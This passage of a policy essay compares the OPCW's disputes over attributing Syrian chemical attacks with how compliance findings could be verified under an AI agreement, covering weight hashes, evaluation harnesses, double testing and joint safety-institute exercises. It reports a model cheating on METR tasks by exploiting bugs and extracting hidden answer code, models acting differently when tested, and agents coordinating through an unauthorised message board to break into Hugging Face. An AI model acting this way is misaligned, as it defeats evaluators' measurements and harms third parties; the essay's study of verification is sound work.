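Russia cast all three vetoes, and Bolivia voted with it each time. The first veto came two days before the JIM published its report on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia argued that the Security Council should read the report before renewing the mandate. After the report came out, Russia demanded changes to the JIM's methods. Bolivia put a rival draft demanding similar changes to the vote, but it received only four votes.

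Attribution had about the same level of support in both organisations, but a proposal failed in the last Security Council vote with 80% of members in favour, while one passed in the Conference in June 2018 with 77% of votes cast. The JIM also had a temporary mandate, so Russia could end it by blocking its renewal, whereas the Conference set no end date for the IIT's work and opponents would need a new decision to stop it.

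The 2021 suspension would have failed if abstentions had counted. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*, 136 of the 193 members took part, so the 87 votes in favour would have been only 64% of the total. In the Executive Council, where abstentions do count, the 2020 decision passed with one vote to spare.

### From the first IIT report to Syria's suspension

In April 2020 the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains the reasoning that if the air force used sarin in 2017, Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole programme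 by then.

Syria did none of the three. The Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW's political bodies. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. According to AP (2026), no member state had received such a sanction before.

The treaty allows a suspension when a state ignores a request to correct a problem, so the Conference did not have to re-examine the IIT's finding on Ltamenah. But Syria could have met the first of the three demands, to declare where it made the sarin, only if the IIT was right. The demand to resolve the open questions rested on years of separate work by the Secretariat, and Syria could have met it while still denying the attacks.

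The sanction did not make the Assad government comply. In November 2021, Director-General Fernando Arias said Syria had not even started on the measures, according to Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021). Syria's envoy, Milad Atieh, called the suspension "politicised" and said it encouraged terrorist groups to keep staging attacks.

### The case against the IIT's mandate

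Russia's legal objection is separate from its complaints about evidence. Its officials have made the argument in pieces over several years, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The OPCW is a technical body and must stay within the Convention. Russia's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW should return to purely technical work (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).
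2. The Convention does not empower the Secretariat to name perpetrators. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman called the IIT "illegitimate" in Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).
3. Attribution belongs exclusively to the Security Council. Aleksandr Shulgin, then Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, said so in January 2019, according to Topky's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*.
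4. A majority of members cannot add the missing power by voting for it. Russia's argument needs this premise, although its officials tend to imply it by saying that the West imposed the IIT on the organisation.

This view implies that the IIT's reports have no standing and that members need not pay for them. China takes a milder position. One of its diplomats said in June 2026 that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates (Xinhua, *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue*, 2026).

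The first premise is largely right, but the second is hard to reconcile with the Convention. Article VIII lets the Conference consider any matter within the Convention's scope, including the Secretariat's powers, and requires it to review compliance. Under the same article, the Secretariat carries out functions that the Conference delegates to it. Other provisions also allow for attribution. A challenge inspection can extend to it, and Part XI requires inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin.

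The third premise overstates the Security Council's role. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary" rather than sole responsibility for peace and security. Article XII of the Convention requires the Conference to bring particularly grave cases to the Security Council, and the Conference can hardly do this without first forming a view of what happened. If only the Security Council could authorise attribution, each permanent member could prevent investigators from naming it or its allies. That would be a bad arrangement, but this does not by itself make Russia's reading wrong. Russia's 2015 vote for the JIM was consistent with that reading, because the JIM had a Security Council mandate.

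The fourth premise is true of amendments, which fail if a single member votes against them. If attribution required an amendment, Syria alone could have blocked it. Supporters answer that the Conference used a power it already had. The dispute therefore depends on whether reviewing compliance includes finding out who broke the rules. It is hard to see how the Conference could review compliance with a ban on use without asking who had used the weapons. This reasoning works better for governments than for Islamic State, which is not a party to the Convention.

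Russia's objection that the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) goes beyond the treaty's text still has some merit. The Convention contains no detailed procedure, such as a right of reply or an appeal, for a standing team that identifies perpetrators, and that gap is a good reason to write one.

The International Court of Justice could help to settle the dispute over the legal standing of the IIT's reports. Article XIV allows the Conference or the Executive Council, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, to ask the court for an advisory opinion, but neither appears to have done so. Even an opinion in Russia's favour would affect only the reports' legal standing, not the laboratory results or physical evidence such as a dented cylinder.

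### Which methods of contestation worked

Russia and Syria have contested findings in many ways, with very different results.

| Target | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Vetoes of the JIM, legal objections to the IIT | The vetoes ended the JIM, but the objections did not stop the IIT |
| Budget and staff | Russia withheld money for the IIT, and its agents tried to break into the OPCW's network | The IIT still published five reports |
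| Access | Syria kept the IIT out and never handed over the Douma cylinders | The reports had less physical evidence |
| Procedure | Complaints about custody, deadlines and missing site visits | Some technical criticism led to better reports |
| Public opinion | The Douma witnesses in The Hague, the BZ claim, the staging claim | A long public argument, with no clear effect on votes |

In 2019 Russia refused to pay into a special fund for attribution, which the OPCW planned to fill from its 2016 budget surplus. Russia asked for its share of the surplus back and threatened to deduct the same amount from its 2019 dues. In late 2023 it was still withholding the part of its contribution that would have funded the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), though it acknowledged that every member must pay its regular dues. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of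 contributions. A state that withheld 5% each year would take 40 years to reach that limit, so this kind of protest carries little penalty.

A much larger shortfall came from the United States, which supports the IIT. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) quotes an expert who said that by October 2026 the country had paid only 20% of the 17 million euros it owed for the year. That would leave 13.6 million euros unpaid, about two thirds of the roughly 20 million that the OPCW was missing according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced a pause in operations from 1 December that would include deployments to Syria, even though donors had already covered the expected costs of those missions. Nothing suggests that the United States was trying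 to influence a finding, but its late payment interrupted more work than Russia's refusal to pay had.

Denying access damaged the reports themselves the most. After Syria failed to hand over the Douma cylinders, critics could complain about the evidence the IIT lacked. A government that blocks a visit therefore also gains an argument against the report.

Specific criticism sometimes improved the work. The IIT replied in technical detail to Ian Henderson's study of the Douma cylinders, which made points similar to Russia's. Critics may also have prompted the fuller chemistry in the Kafr Zita report, though the IIT did not say so. Broad accusations gave investigators much less to check. In the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2025), Russia's representative alleged fabricated evidence and "mock witnesses" without giving specifics.

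**Public opinion.** Any effect of Russia's campaign is hard to see in the voting figures. Shulgin himself noted that support had risen from 82 states in June 2018 to 99 that November, when members approved a budget with money for attribution. He blamed the rise on Western disinformation and pressure. The campaign may have persuaded some of the 34 states that abstained in 2021, or some of the 57 that did not vote, but those states may equally have wanted to stay out of a quarrel between larger powers.

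Russia has lost influence inside the OPCW. It missed re-election to the Executive Council by one vote in 2023, when it received 65, and lost again with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026 (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). Its invasion of Ukraine probably explains more of this than its position on Syria does. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) that the voting formula had forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals. But even if all 46 of those supporters also voted for Estonia, which won the second seat with 111 votes, Estonia would still have beaten Russia by 65 to 46 without them.

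Tarabrin also objected that a single military and political bloc would hold more than a third of the Executive Council's seats. The concern is fair, because 14 members voting together can block any substantive decision. But they would need 14 more votes to pass one, so the bloc's power would be roughly like the veto Russia has by itself in the Security Council.

### The weapons Syria had not declared

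In February 2025, two months after the fall of the Assad government, the new authorities told the OPCW that they recognised all its mandates, including the IIT's. Accepting findings against a defeated enemy is politically easy for them, but they also opened sites and archives. The OPCW says its teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples by late May 2026. The Assad government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved.

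In May 2026 a team searching undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central areas found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the finds included more than 70 munitions and raw ingredients for sarin (The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026)). Laboratories had also found one chemical warfare agent in samples taken from buried barrels in August 2025, and a second in samples from January 2026.

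In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions from Syria whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. The bombs were empty (Defence24, *Assad's chemical legacy*, 2026), so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no nerve agent. In early November another team identified what the OPCW believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

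Syria's new government has also had failures. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that it had reported to the OPCW, and its army opened an investigation. Threats forced inspectors to leave the country in March 2026, and Syria says that some visits were cancelled because of Israeli air strikes. In September, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open.

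### Restoring Syria's vote

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. Syria had not completed them, but in November 2025 the Conference authorised the Executive Council to restore its rights anyway, in light of "any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)). Russia had no seat on the Council but later welcomed the decision.

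States set a factual test for lifting Syria's suspension, then replaced it with a political judgement. This was sensible because the officials who had obstructed the OPCW were gone and their successors needed a reason to keep cooperating. But the next state to face suspension will know that members can relax the conditions. The Council at least did not pretend that Syria had met the original test, and all of Syria's obligations remain in force.

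### What the discoveries prove

The finds show that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The Assad government had insisted that it handed over its entire arsenal, while the Secretariat reported year after year that it could not confirm this. A British diplomat also said that the discovery "unequivocally" disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*). Hidden bombs alone do not show that the programme was still active, because they could be left over from before 2014. Production dates, maintenance records or orders in the documents would be better evidence.

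Russia doubts that the weapons belonged to the former government. Its representative told the Security Council in September that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons. Both are true, but neither explains the aerial bombs well, because the armed groups had no air force to drop them. The former government also held most of the coast throughout the war. Russia's demand for verifiable evidence is still reasonable, and the OPCW could meet much of it by publishing where it found each type of munition, with photographs and markings.

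According to the American representative at the same meeting, the discoveries included M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to the munitions used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013. They make it harder to argue that the Syrian military had no such weapons, but they do not show which aircraft bombed Khan Shaykhun or who fired the rockets at Ghouta. They add almost nothing on Douma or Kafr Zita, where the munitions were chlorine cylinders.

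Investigators could learn more by comparing the intact bombs with old evidence, such as the photographs of the apparent filler cap in the Khan Shaykhun crater. Russia objects to a 2025 decision that allows faster destruction of chemical weapons on site because it considers the decision a dangerous precedent. Abdulghany supports the destruction but wants inspectors to document the weapons and preserve samples first, because Syria is preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons and the court may need that evidence.

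## Applying custody and double testing to AI evidence

An agreement to limit AI would need compliance findings, meaning statements of fact by an expert body that bear on whether a party has kept the agreement. A finding could concern:

- a model's identity, for example whether the model a company offers to the public is the one evaluators examined
- its training record, for example whether the developer used more computing power than the agreement allowed
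- its measured abilities, for example whether it can help an amateur make a chemical weapon.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss inspections of this kind that states could set up in future. One rule they consider would require developers to test whether a new model gives people easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. They argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors must first establish which models, data and code a party used. Establishing what a party used is largely a question of custody.

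Under their plan, inspectors check that a party's declared uses of large-scale computing are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones, for example in a hidden data centre. The bombs that the Assad government never declared show why both checks are necessary, since even a perfect chain of custody for a declared model provides no evidence about an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that parties could get around the first three until researchers solve a list of open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but they depend on people who may be loyal to the accused party or afraid of it, as in Syria.

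### What counts as the sample

A soil sample contains the chemical that the laboratory has to identify, but an AI model's test score depends on more than the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also depends on the evaluation harness, which is the software, tools and settings that evaluators use to run the model. The evidence therefore has to include the weights, the harness and the logs of the test.

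*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep the full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers, and record the model version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote this advice for ordinary third-party evaluators, but the list would work well as the AI equivalent of the OPCW's sample collection form.

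Even a complete record will not let someone else reproduce every answer. A model's answers may vary even when evaluators set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests. A second evaluator should therefore compare scores over repeated runs and not expect identical transcripts.

Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested, which soil cannot do.

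### Sealing a file

Inspectors could seal a model with a hash value, the kind of short code that Ukraine used to protect its recordings from Mariivka. They would calculate the hash of the weights at the developer's data centre, and both sides would sign a record of it. The inspectors would not have to take the weights away, and the hash would reveal nothing useful about how the model works.

The evaluator should also sign each log entry with a secret digital key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed. If each entry also contains the hash of the one before, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without causing a mismatch in the next one. The evaluator could still rewrite the entire log and sign it again, so it should give the latest hash to the other side at the end of each day.

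A hash has two weaknesses as a seal. First, it is too strict for some purposes, because compressing a model's weights to save money changes the hash completely but leaves the model nearly the same. A mismatch therefore calls for an explanation but does not prove a breach. Second, a hash cannot show that the sealed file is the model in use. A developer could present a weak model to the inspectors and run a stronger one elsewhere, much as a government could offer soil samples from uncontaminated ground. To catch this, inspectors would need some of the evidence that Baker and colleagues describe, such as on-chip records of what the chips ran.

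Outside evaluators may never have access to the weights. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, sending requests to a server and receiving the model's replies. An evaluator working this way cannot calculate a hash of the weights. NAAIMES also warns that different providers may run the same model with materially different capabilities. Testing through an API therefore resembles testing soil that the accused state dug up itself. A company and an evaluator it has invited may accept this arrangement, but rival states would want stronger evidence.

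### Who keeps the reference copy

Samples of AI evidence are easier to split than chemical samples. Digital copies are exact, so inspectors do not have to mix the material to make the portions match, as they do with soil. A stored copy also does not break down as sarin does, so an inspectorate could retest a model years later and know that it had the same file.

But whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. Unlike soil from Douma, which had no commercial value, the weights of a leading model may be among its developer's most valuable secrets. If inspectors archived a reserve copy, as the OPCW does with the reserve portion of a sample, it would become a target for thieves.

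Leaving the only copy with the developer would avoid that risk, but the developer could lose or destroy it. The OPCW lost the Douma cylinders after leaving them with Syria. A hash would reveal whether a file had been substituted, but it could not restore a missing one. Giving the inspectorate an ordinary copy would also be risky, since Russian agents tried to break into the OPCW's network in 2018.

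The inspectorate would do better to store an encrypted copy and divide the key among five parties, any three of whom could open the copy together. If the accused state held one share, it could not block a retest alone or stop the others from checking the file. Two dishonest key-holders could not steal the model, because they would be one share short.

The tests could take place in what Baker and colleagues call trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Evaluators would bring in their harness and take out only the scores and agreed logs.

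Logs can contain secrets too. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR said the review was meant only to check for confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agreement between states should let the tested party ask inspectors to remove a secret from a report, but not to suppress the finding.

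If a party refuses all access, Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that it has broken the agreement, an approach they take from nuclear non-proliferation, or treating the refusal as a procedural violation. The second option is safer. A company may refuse because it fears theft, and its refusal, like the Assad government's refusal to admit the IIT, does not show what inspectors would have found.

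### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its model. These features preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

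The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. These are four of the six levels that ARC Prize tested:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness moved the score by 35.9 percentage points at "max" effort and 45.1 at "high". The effect of effort also depended on the harness. Changing the effort moved the score by up to 45.2 points in the Standard harness but by only 3.2 in the Provider Adapter. A protocol that fixed the effort but not the harness would therefore still allow large differences in the score.

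Both scores are valid, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. If a rule limited what a model can do, the Provider Adapter score would be more relevant, because it shows what the model achieves with tools that already exist. However, the record behind that score is less complete, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

The choice of harness had already caused a dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company ran it with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, the model solved all six levels of one game, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The objection was useful because it named the settings, so others could check it. ARC Prize now reports and labels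 both kinds of result.

OpenAI was arguing for a higher score. Under an agreement that capped a model's abilities, a developer would want a lower one and would defend whichever harness made its model look weaker. The inspectorate should hear the developer's objections to a harness, but should not let the developer choose it.

Labels also matter once results leave the laboratory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. TNW admitted that its own coverage made the same mistake. Lavrov's BZ claim misled people in a similar way, by presenting a result from a control sample as if it came from Salisbury.

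### Three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

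The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust.

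Suppose an agreement set a limit of 24 hours. The model would comply by METR's usual method, but the same test data would put it over the limit if the evaluators discarded the cheating or counted it as success. The results would differ without any tampering or arithmetical error.

Even if the parties agreed on how to treat cheating, they would still have to state which number counts. The interval from 5 to 40 hours includes the limit, so the model complies if the rule uses the central estimate and breaks the limit if it uses the upper end. The choice of number determines who bears the uncertainty, since the upper end favours caution and the lower end favours the developer.

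Discarding the suspicious attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Where possible, evaluators should fix the loophole and run the task again. They should also all give the model the same instructions, because METR believes the exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

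METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but in a compliance case an independent evaluator would have to confirm scores supplied by the tested company.

### What a protocol must fix in advance

NAAIMES considers it best practice for evaluators to write down and approve their experiments before they get access to the model, a step called preregistration. Astra and Sol show how much the document has to cover:

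- **Model:** the hash of the weights or, if evaluators have only an API, the exact version, and whether its safeguards are on.
- **Harness and settings:** the code, tools, instructions, reasoning effort and limits on length, approved as one combination.
- **Questions:** which ones evaluators may use to adjust the harness and which they must save for the final score. NAAIMES suggests saving 20 to 30% as a starting point.
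- **Runs:** how many times the model attempts each task, and whether one success is enough.
- **Cheating and faults:** how evaluators recognise them, who decides, and when they must repeat a task.
- **Grading:** who or what marks the answers, and how people check an automated grader.
- **Decision rule:** which score, or which end of the interval, the inspectorate compares with the limit.

Publishing the questions in advance would let the developer train the model on them. The inspectorate could instead publish a hash of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards, so anyone could check that it had not replaced them.

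A fixed harness may also miss what a new model can do with better tools. Evaluators should therefore be free to run more experiments after the agreed test, as long as they report them separately. Without separate reporting, they could try one harness after another until they got the result they wanted.

### Two evaluators and a known answer

Two evaluators could test copies of the same sealed model on separate computers. Before they compared results, each would give the inspectorate a hash of its complete results file. Neither could then change its score to match the other's without leaving evidence. The file should include a long random number so that nobody could work out the score by hashing every plausible result.

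If both evaluators use the same harness, a bug in it will mislead them both, just as two laboratories will both detect contamination that entered a soil sample before it was divided. The evaluators should first run a harness they have agreed on, and then each should run its own. Matching results on the agreed harness would show that both had carried out the test properly. If their own harnesses supported the same conclusion, that conclusion would be unlikely to depend on a quirk of the software.

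A joint test is not always a double test. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes both examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of their work as "separate but complementary tests". Such tests cover more ground, but neither institute checks the other's result.

Evaluators would also need an equivalent of the OPCW's control samples and blanks. The control could be a model that the organiser has trained to have a particular ability, and the blank could be a similar model without it. Evaluators would receive both, along with the real model, under code names. An evaluator who missed the ability in the control would have weak grounds for declaring the real model harmless. One who found it in the blank would probably have a faulty harness or grader.

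A model is harder to disguise than a chemical sample because evaluators may recognise the model by its style or speed. Control tasks, whose correct outcome is known in advance, are more practical. If a model appears to solve a task the organiser has made impossible, it has found a loophole or the grader has made a mistake. If a capable model fails a trivial task, the test environment may be broken.

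As a simpler check, NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others and investigating any large difference. This helps catch a badly configured model, but it is a poor control if the only published scores come from a developer under suspicion.

### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

The nearest equivalent to the OPCW's proficiency tests is a series of exercises by the same international network, under its earlier name as well as its present one. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the results at first differed by more than 5 percentage points:

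| Institute | First result | Result after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | No change reported |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | No change reported |

The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the differences came from limits on answer length and from how the software extracted the final answer from the text. If an agreement had set a limit of 90%, the model would have complied according to Singapore's first result but been in breach according to the other two.

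The American and British results still differ by 1.6 points, about twice their combined uncertainty if the margins are standard errors (√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8). In a compliance case, a gap that size would justify another look at the methods.

Working together was a good way to find the error, but Singapore's corrected figure could not count as a third independent confirmation because Singapore had already seen the other figures. Singapore published both its original and corrected figures, as the OPCW did when it corrected its report on Ukraine, and an AI inspectorate should do the same.

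The institutes also tested the model's reading comprehension, and this time they deliberately wrote different instructions. The American institute's were more detailed and told the model to reason step by step. It obtained a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore's institute and 73.3 for Britain's. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator did not elicit the model's best performance.

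The organisers ran this exercise to improve their methods, not to grade the institutes, so it was not a proficiency test. They knew the answers to the mathematics problems but not the score the model would get in a flawless test, so all three institutes could have agreed on a wrong score. An organiser could turn such an exercise into a proficiency test by including models with known abilities and grading each institute by name, as the OPCW does with its laboratories.

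The next exercise came closer to the OPCW's duplicate analysis. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia independently ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

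For the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common set-up for testing hacking skills. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models attempted 119 challenges, normally ten times each. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so further attempts helped little.

Repeating the tests also could not correct faults in the challenges themselves. The instructions for one challenge referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test computer could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A second institute using the same challenges would have repeated these errors and appeared to confirm the result.

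Another part of the exercise tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI models and human graders assessed the agents' behaviour. The organisers put the AI grades on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, a precaution they had learned from the previous exercise. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Because AI graders could be wrong this often, an inspectorate should not base an accusation on their grades alone.

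The published results also contain a labelling mistake, the equivalent of swapping two jars. The institutes anonymised the models in the hacking tests as E and F. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse as the temperature setting rose, while Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the labels. Signed logs would preserve the correct data but would not prevent this mistake, which someone made when writing up the results. An inspectorate would need someone who did not write the report to check every label and number against the logs before publication.

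## Keeping AI findings separate from political decisions

A testing protocol does not settle who may order a test, who may announce that a party broke the agreement, or what happens to that party next. The OPCW's members left some of these questions open and then fought over them for years. Negotiators of an AI agreement could settle these questions before anyone knows which party the answers will hurt.

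### Starting an inquiry and naming the violator

Any party, or the head of the agreement's inspectorate, should be able to start an inquiry without a vote. In 2014 no state demanded an inspection of Syria, so the OPCW's Director-General had to negotiate access with the government under suspicion. An AI agreement could list the events that justify an inquiry, such as a serious incident, a whistleblower's documents or a mismatched hash. Parties could stop an inquiry only by a three-quarters vote, which is the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections.

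A head with this power would choose the targets and face accusations of bias. An inquiry can also do damage even if it finds nothing, because inspectors see secrets and suspicion hurts a company's business. This is a good argument for leaving the choice to states, but governments may stay silent to protect their trade or their own secrets. The risk of damage is a stronger reason to begin with a request for documents and to require more evidence before inspectors enter a data centre.

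The original text of an AI agreement should also empower inspectors to name the party responsible for a violation, and give that party the right to reply and appeal. Russia could dispute the IIT's mandate partly because OPCW members added attribution by a vote 21 years after the treaty came into force. Some states may refuse to join an agreement with such a clause, and inspectors who can assign blame may get less access. Syria admitted the FFM, which could not name anyone, but kept out the IIT, which could.

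This argument is weaker for AI, at least in a known data centre, because inspectors who find a forbidden training run there will usually learn whose it is. Responsibility is harder to assign when an incident crosses borders. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, heads a government task force on AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him telling developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Inspectors can establish which model broke in and who was running it. The agreement should leave courts and states to decide whether the developer or its government is to blame, because that is a legal and political judgement.

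### Choosing evaluators and answering a refusal

The OPCW's Director-General picks the laboratories for each case in secret, so outsiders could not check whether a British one had tested the Salisbury samples. An AI inspectorate could grade evaluators as the OPCW grades laboratories, then choose two at random, excluding any from the accusing or accused state. But few organisations can test a leading model well, and a random draw may miss the best of them. A developer may also give more access to an evaluator it knows and trusts. The inspectorate could preserve some of that trust by letting the accused strike a few names before the draw.

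The Assad government kept the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team out of Syria, and its defenders could then complain about missing evidence. An AI agreement should therefore make the response to refused access automatic. The inspectorate should announce the refusal at once, offer a form of access that better protects the party's secrets, and impose a penalty if the party still refuses after a deadline. This might penalize an innocent party that has valuable secrets.

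The argument for going further and presuming guilt is that a violator may otherwise be better off refusing an inspection. Suppose an inspection has an 80% chance of exposing a violation, and the penalty for exposure is 100 units. The violator is then better off refusing whenever the penalty for refusal is below 80. Parties can remove this incentive without claiming to know what the inspectors would have found, by raising the penalty for refusal in steps until it is close to the penalty for a serious breach.

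### Dissent, publication and votes

Evaluators who disagree with a report should be able to attach their reasons to it. That option might have kept Henderson's study of the Douma cylinders from leaking, though a hostile government could quote the dissent alone. The OPCW's single agreed text did not prevent the dispute, but some would prefer that approach because states may find it easier to act on one clear conclusion. In an AI evaluation, the reasons for dissent might include instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, and those passages would have to go into a sealed version for the parties.

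The inspectorate should publish the protocol, the scores, the hashes and the key showing which tasks were controls, so that anyone could quickly check a claim like Lavrov's about BZ. It should withhold the model's weights, the dangerous questions and any working attack. Even so, rivals can learn something about a model from its scores. A confidential report also lets a government correct a breach quietly, without losing face. Delaying publication by perhaps 30 days would preserve most of that advantage, and publication would then follow automatically.

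States should vote on the consequences of a finding, never on whether it is true. The accused state should have no vote, and abstentions should not have the effect of votes against, which they had in the Executive Council's 2020 decision on Syria. If an agreement had ten parties and all nine besides the accused voted, a two-thirds majority would require six votes.

Six votes cannot make the United States or China stay in an agreement. Either could leave if the others outvoted it on something important, and an agreement that lacked either one would be worth little. A veto may be necessary to keep them as members. If so, the drafters should limit it to penalties. If a powerful party could also veto the opening of an inquiry, the inspectorate's mandate or its report, it could prevent anyone from finding out what it had done.

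### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

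The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except for a general description of the terms. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

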